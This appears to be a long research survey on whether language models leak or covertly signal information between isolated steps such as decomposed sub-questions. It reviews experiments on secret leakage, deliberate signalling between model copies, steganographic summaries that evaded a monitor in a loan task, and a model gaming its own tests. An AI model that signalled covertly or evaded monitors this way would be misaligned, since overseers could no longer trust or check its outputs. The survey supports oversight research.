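They also tested misleading hints from a user, but compared their deletion method only with the untreated model and with an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, so that experiment can't show whether the drop from 21.3 points to 9.2 would recur on a current model. On the questions with these hints, deleting uncredited material raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.873 on Qwen and from 0.335 to 0.924 on Gemma, while the instruction raised it only to 0.475 and 0.574. If a designer can identify the hint, removing it at the start seems better than hiding it only from the sub-answerers.

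Changes in training are another reason not to apply the 2023 percentages to current models. *RFEval* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, at successive stages of their training. In two model families, training on example answers mostly preserved the faithfulness of the reasoning, but adding reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer consistently lowered it. These models reasoned in a single context, so the result doesn't show how isolation would affect them.

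There is more evidence on the loss of accuracy from isolation. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,433 factual questions from six sets, with no search tool. They prepared a list of sub-questions for each question and checked it by hand, so that bad decomposition could not explain a wrong answer. The models answered the parent question directly, answered all the sub-questions in one context, or answered each sub-question separately without seeing the parent question.

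Averaged equally across the six sets, separate answers were less accurate than answers in one context by 3.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the smaller models, the difference was close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B, while separate answers were about a point more accurate for Qwen2.5 72B. The differences for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are close to the 3.8 points of 2023, but the questions and prompts were so different that this may be a coincidence. The single-context prompts also included worked examples, which may account for some of the single-context advantage.

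Compared with answering directly, answering sub-questions separately helped the smaller models a lot in some cases. Qwen2.5 72B gained 29.3 points on one set. GPT-5.1 lost accuracy on five of the six sets, by up to 7.8 points. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that strong models already split questions internally and sometimes reach a correct answer by a shortcut, without knowing the facts in between. A list of sub-questions prevents this shortcut. An overseer might not mind losing those answers, since the model could not have supported them step by step.

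When GPT-5.1's direct answer conflicted with the answer from separate sub-questions, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong. As a detector of wrong direct answers, this conflict scored between 0.65 and 0.77 depending on the set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can't detect a mistake that appears in both answers.

### How small would a sub-question have to be?

In these experiments, the decomposer could write sub-questions of any length. Christiano had a much stricter limit in mind for iterated amplification, his proposal for training an AI system under human oversight. In it, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model, the model learns to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

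Christiano worried that some texts, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a piece of blackmail, might corrupt whoever reads them, whether a person or a model that has learned to imitate one. A copy corrupted by such a text might write it into sub-questions for other copies, which could pass it on, so one corrupted copy among thousands would be enough to start the spread. His remedy, low-bandwidth oversight, is to let each copy read only inputs from a set small enough for people to check in advance that none is harmful. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably not be. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Copies could still forward longer material to each other without reading it.

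A limit this tight can keep out a persuasive argument, because an argument takes many bits to express. It would do little to keep out a user's one-bit hint, because a choice among 10⁸ inputs can carry up to 26.6 bits. To keep out the hint, the designer would also have to control how the decomposer chooses among the permitted inputs.

Low-bandwidth oversight would also make some tasks impossible, or at least much harder. If a person can only ever receive one of 10⁸ inputs, a list of their replies to each input could in principle replace them. The whole system can therefore do only what a very large number of such lists could do together, even though writing a single list would take about 2,850 years of nonstop work at 15 minutes a reply.

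In discussions with Christiano, Wei Dai argued that a system like this would not reason the way a person does, because people have a lot of knowledge that they cannot put into words but can use when they see a whole task. A good translator, for example, chooses a word partly by how the entire sentence sounds, and would do worse seeing only two words at a time. Christiano accepted this loss and thought the system could learn to safely use outside help, including human translators. Philosophical questions look harder still, because someone would have to spell out in advance how to think about them, in steps small enough for the permitted inputs.

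Christiano was more optimistic about recognising images. He described a game in which two debaters make claims about a picture to a judge who can't see it. One says that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then that two lines meet at a certain angle at the edge of the left ear, and the claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano had played three rounds and thought that an honest debater could win easily. He also thought that a system of small sub-questions could follow the same steps in reverse, from pixels up to the cat. That may be so, but a decomposer that can take in only a few pixels at a time would first have to find the ears, which the debaters knew were worth mentioning because they had seen the whole picture.

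### Fresh contexts for long documents

Developers now give sub-tasks fresh contexts for the more practical reason that models work less well when their context is full of other material. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated problems from a school mathematics competition into one prompt and marked only the last. All five open models they tested did worse on the last problem when others came before it. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, though cost limited the test of these models to comparing one problem with four.

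Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it writes. In three of the open models, between 10% and 16.5% of attention went to the earlier problems while the model was solving the last one. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They also counted answers that hit the length limit as wrong, which may account for some of the decline. If their explanation is right, a fresh context removes distractions along with useful information, which might help explain why isolation raises accuracy in some experiments and lowers it in others.

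Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, built about the simplest system of this kind. The model has two tools, one to read a chosen stretch of a document and one to give a task it has written to a copy of itself in a fresh context. The copy returns only its final answer, and it can start further copies. Each context can hold 8,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

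A sub-agent, as developers call such a copy, gets a fresh context to save space, and nothing in the design keeps information about the parent question out of that context. Every copy receives the same background on the overall task, and the delegating copy can include anything in the sub-task, even a user's hint. It usually should include a good deal of detail. For example, to find out how many sections of a document contain more sentences with names than without, the delegating copy must specify exactly what the others should count and how they should report it. An overseer therefore can't assume that a sub-agent is isolated from the user's opinions just because it started with a fresh context.

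Sandlund reports that models without special training delegated badly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the untrained Qwen3.6 used sub-agents only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read a whole document too long for one context, or gave a sub-agent the original question word for word, which in the band example would reveal both bands and the hint. Claude Opus 4.6 took more account of its context limit, but it started so many copies that 100 questions cost $300, and it still counted too many items. These observations come from one unusual set of tools, and the models had no worked examples to follow. Madhwal and colleagues found that an open model with about 70 billion parameters could write usable sub-questions for most of the factual questions they checked, while weaker models often struggled.

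Sandlund then trained the Qwen model on artificial examples of good delegation. On a test of counting and comparing items scattered through a document, it scored 0.561 at 80,000 tokens, compared with 0.539 for GPT-5.4 with the whole document in its context. At 160,000 tokens the Qwen model fell behind, 0.464 to 0.556, and at 320,000 the two were almost level. Sandlund describes the small model as performing as well as GPT-5.4 beyond 40,000 tokens, which is generous given the result at 160,000. There were only 30 questions at each length, so a few different answers would change these comparisons.

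On another task, finding the most common words in a document, the trained model's score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. The copies passed on summaries of their counts that left out too much. A word that was fairly common everywhere could be missing from every summary, and no later copy could recover it because none had seen the text.

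## Do models pass information between isolated contexts without being trained to?

With context isolation, a user's hint can reach a sub-answerer mainly through how the decomposer words the sub-questions. The decomposer could leak the hint or signal it deliberately, and experimenters have looked for both in models that weren't trained to do either.

Experiments on this question differ in how far they measure capability and how far they measure propensity. Capability is what a model can do when someone asks it to and sets up the conditions. Propensity is how often the model does it unasked in ordinary work. Instructing a model to send a covert signal tests capability. Overseers mostly want to know the propensity, which is harder to measure. The leakage experiments fall in between, because nobody asked the models to leak, but the experimenters picked secrets, tasks and readers that would make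 a leak easy to see.

### Guarded numbers

Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a secret number of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They then asked the models for unrelated things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret.

To test whether the harmless replies still depended on the secret, the experimenters trained separate readers for each of the eight models. The main readers were small language models, trained on replies whose secret was known and tested on held-out replies. For each secret length, the experimenters drew 1,000 random secrets and collected ten replies per secret for each type of request. Readers trained on the same replies with the secrets shuffled did almost no better than chance, so the readers trained with the correct secrets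 must have picked up something in the text.

When the secret was one digit long, the readers were always right on six of the eight models. With two digits, they recovered every tested secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four, they recovered the whole number in 82% of cases on Opus and 44% on Gemini, where a guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With eight, they did best on Gemini, recovering 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by guessing.

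GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked some information about one- and two-digit secrets, but Fairoze and colleagues report that neither leaked more than chance at four or more digits. But in their own figures for eight-digit secrets, readers got the first digit right more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast apparently leaked some information at that length too.

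These figures are the best from 18 types of request and several kinds of reader. The 82% also depended on follow-up requests based on the digits the reader had already recovered, and fixed requests gave 44% on Opus. The two-digit result is a little less impressive because every secret in the test had also appeared in training, so the reader only had to recognise traces of a number it had already been trained on. Such recognition can't explain the four-digit result with fixed requests, because only five of the 98 test values had appeared in training.

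Requests for many numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. Sub-questions are rarely lists of random numbers, but in a second experiment ordinary requests leaked too. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, gave six of the models a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before the readers saw them. A reader working from a numerical summary of each reply's meaning still recovered the digit 61% of the time on Opus 4.6, and a reader that used the length of the replies was right 41% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 10% for guessing. Each of the six models leaked significantly on at least one measure. There were only 80 test cases per model, and ordinary requests may have leaked here because a one-digit secret is easier to recover than a two-digit one.

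### Avoiding the protected value

Fairoze and colleagues suspect that the instruction to protect the number causes much of the leak. A model told not to reveal 42 avoids writing it even where it would be harmless. If two-digit numbers were chosen evenly at random, 42 would appear about once in a hundred. If a model chose evenly but never wrote 42, someone who collected 200 of its numbers would find 42 missing, along with about 13 other values missing by chance. After 1,000 numbers, 42 would probably be the only one missing. Real models do not choose numbers evenly, which is one reason a reader has to learn each model's habits first.

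They call this avoidance suppression and measure it as

1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the protected number turns up among the numbers of that length that the model writes, and P(uniform) is how often it would turn up if the model chose evenly. A model that never writes the secret scores 1, and a model that writes it as often as chance predicts scores 0.

Several results fit this explanation. When the context also contained other numbers of the same length, the readers guessed those no better than chance, even for models whose protected number they could recover. Across the eight models, models that suppressed more also leaked more, although this correlation comes mainly from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. The order among the three leakiest models is unclear.

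The wording of the instruction also mattered. The reader got 64% of Opus 4.6's digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5%, which is below chance, under a single line asking the model to keep the secret private. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under all five wordings. However, the reader had learned only from replies given under one standard instruction, so part of the drop for Opus could come from the reader being less able to decode replies given under other wordings. Fairoze and colleagues also found much less suppression under the casual wordings, which makes a real drop in leakage more likely.

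But avoiding a single number can't be the whole explanation. Even 2,000 four-digit numbers chosen uniformly at random would leave about 8,200 of the 10,000 possible values unwritten, so the secret's absence would hardly stand out. The models must also be changing something broader, perhaps by avoiding numbers that look like the secret. And when the experimenters had deleted all the digits, the readers could not see which numbers were missing.

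A judge that checks text for a stated or implied secret will miss this kind of leak, because a reply without a 42 in it looks like any other reply. The trained reader gets only the same text, but it has learned from thousands of the same model's replies how they shift as the secret changes. An overseer who reads one transcript hasn't learned those patterns and would also miss the leak.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a user's hint, because the reader has to recover a yes or no. Assistants often store facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 such memories about one user, had it do routine writing tasks, and trained a reader to tell whether a particular memory had been in the context. In one example, the context included the fact that the user had read two books about adoption,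 and Opus wrote an email explaining changes in someone's productivity at work. The email never mentioned the books, but the reader correctly inferred that the memory had been in the context.

On average, the trained reader flagged about 64% of the memories that were present and about 32% of those that were absent. A second language model, acting as a judge, looked for each memory in the text and flagged 8.2% of those present and 2.4% of those absent. At the judge's false-alarm rate, the reader found 14.0% of the memories that were present, which is more than the judge found but still misses most of them. If a memory is present half the time, a yes-or-no verdict with the reader's usual error rates provides only about 0.07 bits of the 1 bit needed to know whether the memory is there.

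### A secret word in a story

Prose can carry traces of hidden information, as numbers can, and a model can sometimes find them without being trained to. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. The copy had no training for this task, but it knew there was a secret word to look for.

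No story contained its secret word, but the second copy still matched word and story 79% of the time for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The connection is often easy to see, as when Sonnet's secret word was "violin" and it wrote about finding an old stringed instrument in a shop. GPT-5.4, the fifth of the main models, scored 42%. Holtzman and West treat this below-chance score as leakage too, because the stories still depend on the word but the reader consistently draws the wrong conclusion.

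GPT-5.4's score of 42% is less reliable than it looks. Each model was tested on 420 comparisons, but these come from comparing just 15 stories, one for each secret word, with one another in every pairing and order. The comparisons are not independent, because one unusual story affects 56 of them. Scores near 80% would probably hold up under a more cautious analysis, but 42% could easily be a result of those particular stories.

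A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image associated with the word, pushed the score below chance for every model except DeepSeek, and down to 25% for Opus. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing crockery and driving at over ninety. Someone who knew the writer was avoiding the word could reverse the answers and do well, so trying harder to conceal the word only changed how it leaked. This resembles the avoidance of protected numbers.

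Short jokes didn't leak the secret word, with scores from 46% to 55%. The reason is that text can't carry information about the secret if it doesn't change with it, and Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Length alone doesn't explain the difference between jokes and stories, since five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories but stayed near chance for every model except Llama 4. A writer of stories has to choose a setting, a character and a plot, and the secret can influence each choice.

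Models could also detect secrets in stories written by a different model. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secret words 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. In the two model families Holtzman and West compared, larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion version reached 84%. All these secrets were single words, and the tasks were creative writing, where themes are easy to spot.

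### Signalling on request

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, asked models to pass on a secret deliberately, whereas in the leakage experiments the secret was not supposed to get through. A sender receives two words, learns which one is the target, and writes a description of each. A receiver, which is the same model in a fresh context, sees both words and both descriptions and has to name the target. The two copies have not agreed on a code, and no examples suggest one. However, both are told the rules, and the receiver is told that the descriptions contain a deliberate signal.

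Shirnin and Kudelya ran each of 300 word pairs twice, once with each word as the target, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times. A receiver that picks the same word both times is right once and wrong once, so the pair does not count as a success. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time.

In the first condition, senders could write anything, and many just wrote which word was the target. In the second, they had to avoid obvious markers. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was not told about the game, checked the descriptions for such markers, and the final score counts any flagged attempt as a failure.

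| Model | No restriction | Told to avoid obvious markers | After failing flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00% | 96.33% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 65.00% | 64.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 53.67% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 24.00% | 23.33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00% | 8.67% | 4.67% |

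Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 91.67% shows that a model can pass one bit to a copy of itself without a casual reader noticing, and without practice or prior agreement. The other scores show that this ability was far from universal in the first half of 2026. A receiver with a fixed preference would score 0%, not 25%, so the lowest scores do not show that the descriptions carried no information. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used its whole length allowance deliberating about how to hide the signal and did not finish its descriptions.

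How covert the successful signals were depends on the observer. The inspector was a weak model told to flag only explicit and obvious markers, and Shirnin and Kudelya acknowledge that some of what it let through could reasonably be called explicit. An overseer who suspected a signal might have caught more, but would also have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

The experimenters also paired senders and receivers from different families, using three of the models and 30 word pairs. Success rates ranged from 40% for Qwen 3.6 Plus signalling to gpt-oss-120b up to 83% for gpt-oss-120b signalling to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same-model rate was 100% only because the experimenters had picked word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. Some of those successes must have been lucky, particularly for gpt-oss-120b, whose same-model rate over the full set was only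 38.67%. The drop from 100% therefore probably overstates how much using the same model helps. Using different models for the decomposer and the sub-answerer might weaken a channel, but these success rates are too high to rely on that as a safeguard.

On the same 30 pairs, Shirnin and Kudelya told the sender to mislead a receiver that was trying to find the target. Under the rule against obvious markers, Gemini 3.1 Pro steered its copy to the wrong word every time. Misleading the receiver takes the same skill as helping it, since the sender only has to signal the other word, but the result means that being able to read hidden signals doesn't protect a receiver from being misled.

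Models can also develop a code through repeated contact. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found this in some pairs of models that learned after each round whether the receiver had guessed a secret correctly. But a receiver without its record of earlier rounds did no better than chance.

### Do these results carry over to sub-questions?

Unlike all of these writers, a decomposer that has read "I think the answer is No" has no instruction to keep the hint secret or to pass it on. The sub-answerer that receives its question hasn't been told that there is anything to find.

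| Setting | Instruction to the writer | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Secret numbers, Fairoze and colleagues | Never reveal this number | A model trained on the writer's replies |
| Stories, Holtzman and West | Do not mention or hint at this word | A model that knows there is a secret and has a word to match |
| Word pairs, Shirnin and Kudelya | Let a later copy find the target | A copy that knows there is a signal |
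| Decomposition | Write useful sub-questions | A copy that only has to answer the question |

If suppressing numbers makes them leak, an ordinary decomposer should leak less than the models in the experiment, because it has no secrecy instruction. A user's hint is not a protected value, so the decomposer has no reason to avoid mentioning it. Fairoze and colleagues say that a general request to be discreet, which names no particular value, would give their reader nothing to use. Telling the decomposer to keep the hint secret, however, might cause the leak that the instruction was meant to prevent.

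The stories suggest the opposite. Holtzman and West also ran their test with only the statement "Your word is" and the word, without asking for secrecy. Four of the five main models scored between 97% and 100%, while Opus stayed at 78%. Moving the secret from the developer's instructions to the user's message, where a hint would normally be, also raised the score for all five. But a model given "your word is violin" and then asked to write a story may reasonably use the word as its theme. A decomposer has less reason to use a user's opinion as a theme, though it may well treat the opinion as relevant.

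The form of the text matters at least as much as the instruction. As with the joke about atoms, a competent decomposer will write "When was Paramore formed?" in nearly the same words whatever the user thinks. Sub-questions that ask for evidence or a judgment leave more room for variation. A decomposer writing five questions about whether an inspection was careless has to choose whom to ask about, which records to mention and what to call the event, and any of those choices could vary with the hint. There are still fewer choices than in a 450-word story, and none of these experiments measured sub-questions directly.

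A trained reader can show that the text depends on the hint, but a sub-answerer has not been trained on thousands of the decomposer's outputs and usually sees only one sub-question. It is therefore unlikely to recover a hint from small shifts in length or word frequency. The hint can still affect its answer, however. If "How early was Paramore formed?" makes an earlier date more likely, the hint has reached the sub-answer even if the sub-answerer could not detect it. None of the three studies tested for this effect. They asked readers to identify a secret, whereas a decomposition experiment would have to measure whether the answers change.

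The nearest evidence on how a user's opinion affects the questions a model writes comes from web-style search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, invented fictional worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents, so that models couldn't answer from memory. A model had to answer a question by searching the documents and opening some of them, and in some runs the user first suggested a wrong answer. Nobody told the model to hide this suggestion or pass it on. The searches are a bit like sub-questions, since each is a short request that the model writes after reading the user's opinion.

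The wrong suggestion lowered the share of runs in which the searches found any evidence for the right answer by 55.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lowered the share of runs in which they gave the right answer, by 43.5 and 42 points respectively. For the four Claude models with usable results, the suggestion had almost no effect on whether the searches found the evidence. How much a user's opinion shapes a model's questions evidently varies a lot between models, even capable ones released around the same time.

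Claude Haiku 4.5 found the evidence just as often with the wrong suggestion as without it, but its accuracy still fell by 15.2 points. In a decomposition system, this would correspond to sound sub-questions but a recomposer that still adopts the user's wrong suggestion. Isolation could not prevent that, whereas for the GPT models the problem began with the searches.

Xiao and Yu's result is stronger evidence for an open channel than for a hidden one. Their search tool matched keywords, so a model that included the user's suggested name in its search would tend to get back documents about that name, whether it was biased or just checking the suggestion first. An overseer could read the name in the search, but one who saw only the searches might think the model, rather than the user, had come up with it.

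Plain oversharing may be a bigger everyday problem than subtle leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined systems in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of a task to other agents. In one healthcare workflow, the final message only confirmed an appointment, but one agent had sent another the patient's complete medical record. Across 4,979 runs, messages between agents contained private information that the task didn't require in 68.8% of cases, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. The standard was strict, the benchmark includes attacks as well as ordinary work, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems in normal use. The leaks were in plain language, so anyone who read the messages could have found them. A decomposer that overshared in the same way would copy the user's hint into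 the sub-question.

The evidence on propensity is thus mostly about information that passes openly. The evidence for covert signals comes from models that had a reason to send them. Some were instructed to, and in the games that Dineen and colleagues ran, the models shared a score that rose when the receiver guessed the secret, even where the sender had been told to keep it confidential. Shirnin and Kudelya warn against inferring that models behave this way in ordinary deployment. But their result means a designer can no longer assume that a fresh context is safe because the copies on either side would be unable to coordinate through ordinary text. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, safety would depend on the model having no reason to signal, and a reward for correct final answers might give it one.

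## Does training on the final answer create hidden channels between steps?

Rewarding a model for correct final answers strengthens whatever habits led to those answers. One such habit could be passing on information that the developer meant to withhold. It is less obvious why the model would do this covertly. In a comment on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Vaniver objected that a model could simply state what it knows.

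Vaniver's note-taking example explains why a model would pass on information that later steps can't otherwise see, but the model could do so openly. Ray's reply gives a reason to hide it. If the original model would rarely state the information outright, training may have to change the model less to produce a subtle signal than an open statement. Ray accepted that ordinary reasoning about ordinary evidence would mostly stay in the open.

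In the band example, suppose users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, and only the decomposer sees their suggestions. A decomposer that passes the suggestion to the recomposer will then raise the score on hard questions. It could write "The user thinks the answer is No" in a sub-question, but if the developer penalises such remarks, or the model rarely makes them, a slanted question may be easier to learn. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' design, the recomposer already sees the suggestion, so passing it on raises the score much less. Hiding the suggestion from more of the system gives better protection at first, but it also increases the reward for passing it on.

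### Would a penalty for drifting prevent it?

In Ray's imagined training loop, the developer samples many chains of reasoning, keeps the successful ones and trains on them. Small variations in wording are noise at first, but some happen to correlate with success, and training makes those more common. The loop also penalises the model for moving too far from the original model, as developers often do. Ray expected this to push the variations into the "null space" of language, where they would incur no penalty.

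Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that the penalty applies even to changes in wording that keep the same meaning. If the original model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack", a trained model that always writes the first has drifted and is penalized. Ray agreed, and made the weaker claim that hidden information would go wherever the penalty was smallest, which is where the original model was least certain what to write.

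The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

Here q(x) is the original model's probability of writing x and p(x) is the trained model's. Suppose the original model writes "formed" and "founded" equally often, and the trained model uses one for a Yes hint and the other for a No hint. Each choice adds log₂ (1 / 0.5), or 1 bit, of drift. If the original model wrote "formed" 99% of the time, the same signal would add almost no drift for one hint and 6.6 bits for the other, an average of 3.3 bits. The average can't be less than the number of bits the signal conveys, provided the original model's wording didn't depend on the hint. So the commenter was right that hiding a signal anywhere adds drift, and Ray was right that some places add much less than others.

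The commenter also argued that a model's grammar is harder to shift than its ideas, so a signal would more likely appear in the content of the text, where people might notice it. A developer could compare the trained model's word predictions with the original's and penalise changes in punctuation or synonyms more heavily. Ray replied that a model's predictions change everywhere as it gets better at a task, so improvement is hard to tell from a hidden signal, and that only experiments could settle the question.

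### The loan experiment

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. A model reads a loan application and writes a summary of the factors that matter most. In a second step, the same model accepts or rejects the application with only the summary in its context. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A separate monitor model, which doesn't change during training, deducts up to 1 point if the summary mentions or alludes to the applicant's nationality.

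The experimenters generated the applications. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if not, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. Without nationality, the best possible average reward is

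0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while a model that knows the nationality can score 1.

The printed prompts don't mention nationality. The first prompt tells the model that a later decision maker will see only its summary, and that it should say nothing about the decision itself. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, has no private scratchpad, so its entire output is visible to the monitor.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a correct decision also strengthens the kind of summary that came before it. The trained model's decisions scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's deductions stayed below 0.002 points. To check that nationality was responsible, the experimenters swapped it in the applications and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The reward fell sharply, so nationality was affecting decisions through summaries in which the monitor found almost no trace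 of it.

These rewards also show how strong a penalty for drift from the original model would have to be. Knowing the applicant's nationality can raise the reward by up to 0.6 points per application. If the original model used two ways of framing a summary equally often, tying the choice to nationality would add 1 bit of drift, so the signal would still increase the total reward under any penalty below 0.6 points per bit. A developer could set a higher penalty, but it would also apply to every useful change in the model's writing. Farquhar and colleagues note that this kind of distance doesn't measure how dangerous a change is or how hard it is to supervise, and that the right penalty strength is hard to judge when the overseer can't detect the bad behaviour.

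### How the summaries differed

Farquhar and colleagues print two summaries of the same loan application, one with a Welsh applicant and one with an English applicant. In both cases, the applicant is a 38-year-old teacher with a master's degree who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary says that she has a very low debt-to-income ratio, that the loan is small compared with her income, and that teaching is a stable profession. The English applicant's summary says that she has very little disposable income, that the loan is therefore still significant, and that it would be prudent to verify her employment history.

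The two summaries differ mostly in emphasis, but the Welsh one also makes a mistake that a careful checker could catch. It derives its "very low" ratio from expenses that take up more than 99% of her income. The English summary is more accurate, so checking it for errors would reveal nothing. An overseer normally sees only one summary, and Farquhar said in the talk *Optimization around Control* that the difference is hard to spot, even for a person, without seeing both side by side.

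The trained model also made an otherwise good application look weak by pointing out missing information. One summary includes the complaint that there is no credit history or stated purpose for the loan. Every application in the experiment lacked both, because the template had no place for them. A reader could confirm the complaint by checking the application, but would still not know that the model made it partly because of the applicant's nationality. A rewrite that preserved the summary's facts and emphasis would probably preserve this signal too.

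### The run with the reversed reward

In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model gained points for discussing nationality. Mentioning nationality explicitly could have earned up to 1 extra point and would also have told the second step exactly what to decide. The model still conveyed nationality through the framing of its summaries, without mentioning it.

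This fits poorly with the usual explanation that a model hides information because training punishes it for being open. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, perhaps because of earlier safety training against open bias. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model produces. If the model almost never wrote "the applicant is Welsh", it almost never received the reward for doing so. But the tone of its summaries varied from the start, so training could reinforce the tones that earned more reward.

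As Vaniver expected, mentioning the nationality openly would have earned more reward, but the model didn't learn to do so in this run. The result fits Ray's reply better, since the deciding factor seems to have been how unlikely the original model was to state the nationality openly. This explanation is a guess based on a single accidental run. Farquhar and colleagues could test it by first training the model to mention nationality freely and then repeating the experiment. If the model then stated the nationality in its summaries, the explanation would look much stronger.

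The result also doesn't show that penalties are harmless. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that when training penalised particular strings in a model's reasoning, the model replaced them with others and its underlying behaviour persisted. So either a penalty or a prior reluctance can make a model less open about information it still uses.

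When neither is present, models are often open about what they have learned. The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* cites an earlier finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that advanced reasoning models that had learned to cheat for reward in coding tasks typically described the cheating in their reasoning. Vaniver's argument predicts this behaviour.

In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, training on the final result visibly changed an earlier step. A model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A reviewer model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. When asked to sort a list, the model learned to write the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Anyone who read the tests could see what was wrong.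 A decomposer might similarly learn to ask questions that make a high score easy to get, without hiding anything in their wording.

### Coordination or a predictable reader?

The first step might pass on nationality in two ways. It might write in a tone that would sway almost any reader, or the two steps might adapt to each other, so that the second learns to pick up signals other readers would miss. Using a different model for the second step would interfere only with the second kind of signal, so it may not close the channel.

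To separate these, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with the trained model's. They measured the advantage of the trained reader as

(trained reader's reward − untrained reader's reward) / trained reader's reward

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this measure started low and gradually rose. Early in training, the summaries influenced the untrained reader almost as much as the trained one, so the first step was mainly exploiting how an untrained model already responds to tone. Later, the trained reader improved while the untrained reader did worse on the new summaries. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the two steps had started to coordinate.

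A high advantage alone would not show this, because the advantage was also about 50% under the paper's own training method, described below, in which nationality had no apparent effect. If the trained reader scored 0.4 there (right 70% of the time), the untrained one scored about 0.2 (right 60% of the time). The trained reader had simply learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries. The same learning could explain some of the rise under ordinary training, but not why the untrained reader got worse.

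In an experiment with another model, the trained reader had no advantage. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes training Qwen-2.5-7B on a similar loan task, with rewards for a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and a penalty for explicit mentions of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy on loan decisions, compared with 70% for the rule based on income and expenses. When later tested as readers of the summaries, the trained and original models both predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time.

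Neither could predict the applicant's nationality from the summary (44% and 46% accuracy), presumably because a favourable tone doesn't reveal which nationality the model favours. A monitor that checks a single summary for signs that the applicant is Welsh could therefore find nothing, even though the tone is obvious and determines most of the decisions. But the experimenters had rewarded the tone directly, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found this channel if rewarded only for correct decisions.

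### How general is the result?

Farquhar and colleagues believed they were the first to show that steganography can arise in a standard reinforcement-learning setup for language models. By their account, researchers in earlier experiments had mostly suggested a scheme to the model. One exception was *Hidden in Plain Text* by Mathew and colleagues (2024), in which hidden communication emerged between several agents under a less common mix of reinforcement learning and training on examples.

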